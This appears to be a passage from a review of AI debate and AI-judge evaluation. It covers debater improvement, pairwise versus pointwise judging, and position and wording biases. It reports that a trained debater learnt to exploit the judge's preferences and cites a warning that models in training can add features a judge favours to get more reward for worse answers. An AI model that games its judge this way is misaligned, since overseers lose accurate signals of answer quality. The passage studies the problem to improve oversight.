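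Win rates don't reliably show whether debaters are improving, since two debaters who improve equally keep winning equally often. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Bob improved for about the first quarter of training and Alice for about the first 40%. After those points, neither improved consistently.

### Comparing two answers or scoring each alone

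A simpler contrast is to show the judge two answers and ask which is better, without a debate. Kenton and colleagues also tried this, giving a reward of 1 to whichever of Alice's two solutions the judge chose and 0 to the other. They had hoped that a correct solution would help the judge recognise a wrong one beside it. Instead, Alice learnt to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed each solution alone, even with the same total number of judgements. She learnt effectively from the comparisons what the judge liked, but the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness.

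This agrees with Tripathi and colleagues, who found that comparisons are easier to distort than separate scores. They warn that a model in training can add whatever features the judge favours and so get more reward for worse answers.

Bias is most likely to change a judge's choice when the two answers are close in quality. Suppose they deserve 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, and confident wording makes the weaker one seem 0.5 better. A judge who compares them directly sees 7.0 against 7.3 and picks the wrong one. If the judge instead scores each answer separately in whole numbers, both get a 7. The wording then has no effect, but the rounding also hides the real difference in quality.

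When a judge scores each answer separately, its leniency no longer cancels out, which matters if the developer uses a fixed pass mark. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) also finds position bias, a preference that depends on where an option appears, in AI judges that score answers against a rubric. In a comparison, a developer can offset position bias by showing each pair in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did with their debates. A bias toward confident wording is harder to offset, because the wording stays with the answer in either order.
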